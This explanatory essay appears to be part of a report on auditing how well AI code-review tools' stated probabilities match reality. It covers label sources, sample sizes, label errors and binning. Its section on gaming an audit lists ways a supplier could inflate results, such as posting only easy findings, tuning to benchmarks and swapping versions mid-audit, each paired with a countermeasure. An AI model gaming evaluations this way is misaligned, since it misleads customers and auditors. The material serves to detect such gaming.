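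An audit can't wait long enough to catch every late bug. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects in January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The researchers estimate that maintainers will fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs from that date within five years, so less than half of those were fixed in the first 18 months. A one-year audit can measure the probability that someone finds a defect within a year, which is lower than the probability that the defect exists. Since the supplier may have replaced the model by then, the auditor should publish the experts' labels after a few weeks and add the late bugs afterwards.

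### Why developers' actions are a biased label

Developers' reactions would be much cheaper to use as labels, but developers don't react to a random sample of findings. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 findings an 80% probability of being real, and 80 are real. Developers fix 50 of the real ones, mark 5 of the false ones as incorrect, and ignore the other 45. Of the 55 findings that developers reacted to, 91% are real, so the reviewer looks underconfident. If the auditor counts the 45 ignored findings as false, only 50% of all findings appear real, and the same reviewer looks badly overconfident. If experts labelled a random sample of the ignored findings, they would find that about two-thirds are real.

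PROBE shows how large the gap can be. AI agents searched the 20 projects for bugs, and at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed in the 18 months. But a panel of AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug on real input, confirmed about 85% of the findings sampled. A person graded 180 of those findings blind and agreed with the panel on 93% of the ones that neither had found inconclusive. An agent that gave every finding a probability of 0.85 would be about right if the label is "real bug", but more than 75 percentage points too high if the label is "fixed by the maintainers".

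The gap also depends on the type of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing code for a supported kind of input made up 8% of findings and 18% of fixes. A reviewer that learned its probabilities from fixes would probably give real arithmetic faults too low a probability, because maintainers seldom get round to fixing them.

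A change to the code doesn't prove that the fault is fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. One edit only reformats the line that the review comment is about, and the next rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In the paper's artificial code histories, a method that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed was wrong in 73% of the cases where the fault remained. The programs were small and written for the study, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in real projects.

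### Amazon's true negatives

Another problem with fix rates is that they can fall because a rule has succeeded, as Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues describe in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*. Developers who learn from a warning stop making the mistake, so they no longer receive the warning. The developers who still receive it are increasingly those who disagree with it.

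The researchers, at Amazon, therefore also counted "true negatives", meaning code that a rule applies to and that follows it. For example, one rule warns about Java programs that open a stream of files and never close it. Code that opens such a stream and closes it is a true negative, while code that never uses these streams isn't counted. For five rules, the researchers found every participating developer who had received a warning and followed that developer's later changes for up to 12 months.

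For the file-stream rule, 246 developers received a first warning, and 142 of them (58%) fixed the problem before merging. Only 62 of the 246 later merged another change that used file streams. Of those 62 developers, 48 followed the rule without a warning, 4 fixed the problem after a warning, and 10 left it unfixed. The fix rate among developers who were warned again fell to 4 in 14 (29%), although 52 of the 62 changes followed the rule when merged.

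True negatives also distinguished between rules that looked similar on other measures. After a few warnings, the fix rates of all five rules settled at around 20%. Two rules about failed batch operations, one for message queues and one for databases, drew almost the same feedback, but developers adopted the database rule much more readily. The worst rule checks whether code that writes to Amazon's storage service names the expected owner of the storage. Among developers with at least three relevant changes, 81% neither learned that rule nor fixed most of its warnings, compared with 19% for the file stream rule.

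However, the study has no comparison group, and some improvement would appear even if nobody learned anything. The data include only developers who had already made the mistake, and a developer who forgets to close a stream one time in five will probably get it right the next time, with or without a warning. Luo and colleagues present the work as an experiment and don't claim statistical significance.

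The method doesn't measure calibration, because a true negative shows only that the code satisfies one rule, not that it is correct. It would still help auditors notice when the base rate is moving. In the earlier payment example, the reviewer's 0.8 became too high because developers had started adding the missing check. A team could have noticed this by counting all changes that retry a payment and how many of them already contain the check. An AI reviewer has no fixed list of the code each finding applies to, so the team would have to write one for the few types of fault it cares about most.

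### Seeded bugs and replays of old ones

An auditor can seed a known bug in a copy of a change and check whether the reviewer reports it. This measures recall well enough if the seeded bugs resemble real ones, but it can't show whether an 80% probability that a change is correct is well calibrated, because the auditor decides how many changes contain bugs. If half of the test changes contain a bug, a reviewer calibrated for a project where 8% do will seem far too optimistic. The test also needs correct code that looks suspicious. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability scanners, has 120 such traps.

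In a replay, the auditor instead runs the reviewer on an old change now known to have introduced a real bug. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, did this at Airbnb with vulnerabilities reported by outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers. They included only vulnerabilities that were present just before the fix and absent just after. They could identify the change that introduced the vulnerability in 40 cases, and the best model found 57% of these. In a separate test on 49 versions of the codebase that still contained a vulnerability, the best model found 69%.

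Any company with similar records could do the same, and the result would apply to its own kind of code. But a replay only includes faults that somebody found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) replays 1,800 reviews, and its best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before merging but 64% of those they found only afterwards. Bugs that nobody has found yet may be even harder for a reviewer to catch.

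The model may also have seen the old bugs and their fixes in training. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks in which models repair known bugs and found that more than 85% of the benchmarks' projects appear in a large public collection of training code. When the researchers removed tasks from two benchmarks because a model had probably seen the fixes, most models' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The effect has shrunk from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns of the same problem with Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, two standard test suites for vulnerability detection.

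Memorised bugs could distort calibration as well as recall. If a model's training data included a famous bug, it can assign 99% and be right every time, but this is no evidence that its 99% is reliable on new code. The safest remedy is to test on private code or changes written after the model's training ended. For public code, the auditor can compare results on bugs fixed before and after that date. Paina and colleagues found no sign that agents were more likely to find bugs with earlier fixes, though the comparison can't rule out memorisation for three models without a published training date.

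| Source of labels | What it measures best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts label a random sample | Calibration, and the rate of missed defects | Bugs that the experts miss |
| Developers' reactions | Whether comments lead to action | The truth of the findings they ignore |
| True negatives | Whether developers have adopted a rule | Every fault outside the rule |
| Seeded bugs | The share of known faults caught | The natural base rate |
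| Replays of old bugs | The share of real past faults caught | Bugs that nobody has found |

Only a random sample of current work, labeled by experts, can test calibration directly. Replays and seeded bugs are a good supplement because they contain many faults, while a random sample of silent changes contains few.

### How many labels an audit needs

If a share p of findings is real, the number of labels needed to estimate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

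n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a true rate of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 246 labels (rounded to 250 in the earlier section on recalibration). The same sample can be used for several comparisons. If 1,000 labels are spread evenly over four languages and five bug types, there are 250 for each language and 200 for each bug type, but only 50 for each combination of language and bug type.

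Estimating scores precisely takes more labels than one might expect. The example of 100 findings in the first section had a Brier score of 0.17 and a skill of 0.32. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the skill runs from about 0.12 to 0.52, even if the base rate is known exactly. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,600 labels.

These figures assume the labels are independent, but several findings on one change often share the same misreading. If each change has five findings and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, the auditor needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many labels, or about 541 instead of 246. Repeating the same test also doesn't add much independent evidence. Kwon ran four review set-ups three times each on eight cases with planted bugs. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up, all three runs gave the same result. One set-up found the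 bug in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a difference that was significant when Kwon counted runs (p = 0.017) but not when Kwon counted cases (p = 0.0625).

Pereira and colleagues deal with this by resampling. They draw a new set of changes at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all the comments on a change together, and recalculate the score. They repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The same method works for Brier and skill scores.

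Suppose experts examine 200 of the 9,000 silent changes and find 4 defective. That 2% rate suggests the reviewer missed about 180 defective changes in all, but the 95% interval is roughly 50 to 450. If 300 of the 1,000 posted findings were real, each on a different change, the reviewer caught 300 of about 480 defective changes, or 63%. Given that interval, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40% to 86%.

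If two experts read the same 200 changes separately, the overlap in their findings also gives an estimate of how many defective changes they both missed. Suppose each finds three defective changes and two of these are the same, so they have found four different ones. The estimated total is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. This assumes that one expert's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice a subtle bug is hard for both to find, so the real total is probably higher.

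Showing that defects are very rare is much harder. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of silent changes are defective, experts would have to examine about 3,000 of them and find no defects, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If they found one defect, they would have to examine about 4,700. At half an hour per change, examining 3,000 changes takes 1,500 hours. If the experts notice only half of all defects, finding none in 3,000 changes shows only that the defect rate is below 0.2%, at the same confidence.

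### Wrong labels and the choice of bins

Wrong labels can make a perfectly calibrated reviewer look miscalibrated. If experts label a share m of real findings as false and a share f of false findings as real, a true share q appears as

observed share = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

If the labels mark 10% of real findings as false and 10% of false findings as real, findings that are real 95% of the time appear to be real 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. Findings that are real 5% of the time appear to be real 14% of the time. A well-calibrated reviewer would therefore look overconfident at high probabilities and underconfident at low ones, and a team that recalibrated it to these labels would make its calibration worse.

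The auditor can reverse the formula if the error rates are known, for instance from findings with known answers. But the correction magnifies chance variation, so estimating a true 80% to within 5 points takes about 460 labels instead of 246. Expert errors distort estimates of rare events more. If 2% of silent changes are defective and experts make the same 10% errors, almost 12% will appear defective. An expert who reports a defect in a silent change should therefore have to reproduce it or persuade a second expert.

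The number of bins also affects the ECE, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose 100 findings have a stated probability of 0.62 and 72 are real, while another 100 have a stated probability of 0.78 and 68 are real. With five bins of equal width, all 200 fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. Their average stated probability and the share that are real are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each is off by 10 points, and the ECE is 0.10.

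Too many bins cause the opposite problem, making a reviewer look worse calibrated than it is. For a perfectly calibrated reviewer whose probabilities are all near 0.8, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.10 with ten findings per bin, and 0.03 with a hundred. The error in the worst bin is even more sensitive to the choice of bins. LApredict's worst bin on Qt was off by 99 percentage points with bins of equal width, but Shahini and colleagues measured only 8 points with bins that each held the same number of predictions.

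*Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) points out that many researchers still use ten bins or fewer, as a meteorologist did in a 1920 table of rain forecasts. An auditor should fix the bins in advance, report results for both kinds of bins, and show how many findings each bin contains. The auditor can also easily simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated reviewer would get with the same probabilities and bins. An observed ECE of 0.05 is weak evidence of miscalibration if the simulation usually gives 0.04.

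### Ways to game an audit

A supplier that knows how the audit works can improve its results without improving the reviewer.

| Trick | Check |
|---|---|
| State the base rate for every finding | Report skill and discrimination within each language and bug type |
| Post only easy findings | Label suppressed findings and silent changes, and report the share of defects caught |
| Tune the reviewer to the benchmark | Use new or private changes that the supplier has never seen |
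| Split one certain fault into several comments | Count each fault once |
| Supply a better version during the audit | Sample from ordinary use and log the version |

A reviewer that gives every finding the overall base rate has an overall skill score of zero, but one that gives each finding the base rate for its language can score higher. Suppose half the findings are in Python, where 70% are real, and half are in Rust, where 30% are. A reviewer that always states 0.7 for Python and 0.3 for Rust, without examining any individual finding, is perfectly calibrated and has an overall skill of 0.16, but its skill within each language is zero.

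Posting only easy findings is harmless if the customer knows about it, but it can make a weak reviewer look strong. Pereira and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 changes that each contained a known bug. AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, while the best systems found about a third. Some products are also cautious by design. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, found that the share of vulnerabilities caught fell by 8.3 points with OpenAI's Codex Security, mostly because it abstained. Abstaining may be a sensible choice, but an audit that looked only at posted findings would not count the vulnerabilities missed as a result.

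Tuning to the benchmark can happen by accident. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri improved their agent's instructions by having a model study its failures, and they acknowledge that the instructions may fit the test cases too closely. A supplier that adjusts its reviewer after every public ranking could do the same. Martian's *code review benchmark*, which compares products from many suppliers, lists leakage into training data as a limitation of its fixed set of old changes, so it also scores reviewers on new ones. For the new changes, a language model checks whether developers later fixed what the reviewer had pointed out. This makes memorisation much less of a problem but brings back the bias that comes from judging reviewers by developers' actions. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, an overview by another supplier, adds that the products work on different mixes of projects, so their scores aren't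 directly comparable.

### Who could run an audit

The customer is in the best position to test calibration. It has the code and the later bug reports, and its engineers know what the software is meant to do. The Airbnb study shows that a company can build a test from records it already keeps. But one company may take a long time to collect enough labels for its rarer languages and bug types. It can also log probabilities only if the supplier provides them.

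An independent evaluator could pool the counts from many customers and compare products under the same rules. Customers could keep their code and report only the stated probability, the label, the language and the bug type. Suppliers' own comparisons are a poor substitute. According to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, each supplier uses its own dataset and comes out ahead. DeepSource acknowledges that it is also a supplier with its own benchmark. The evaluator should choose the sample and be free to publish a bad result, whoever pays for the work.

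A regulator could require suppliers to log suppressed findings, announce model changes and give auditors access, though it is less suited to labelling findings. These rules are most justified where a missed defect can hurt people who did not choose the software, such as in medical devices or cars.

No standard or legal duty appears to specifically cover the confidence stated by code-review tools. The closest is general guidance in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which, as Kwon notes, calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system. The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum level of calibration for AI reviewers. Laws against misleading advertising might apply to a supplier that published a false probability, but they don't require suppliers to publish probabilities.
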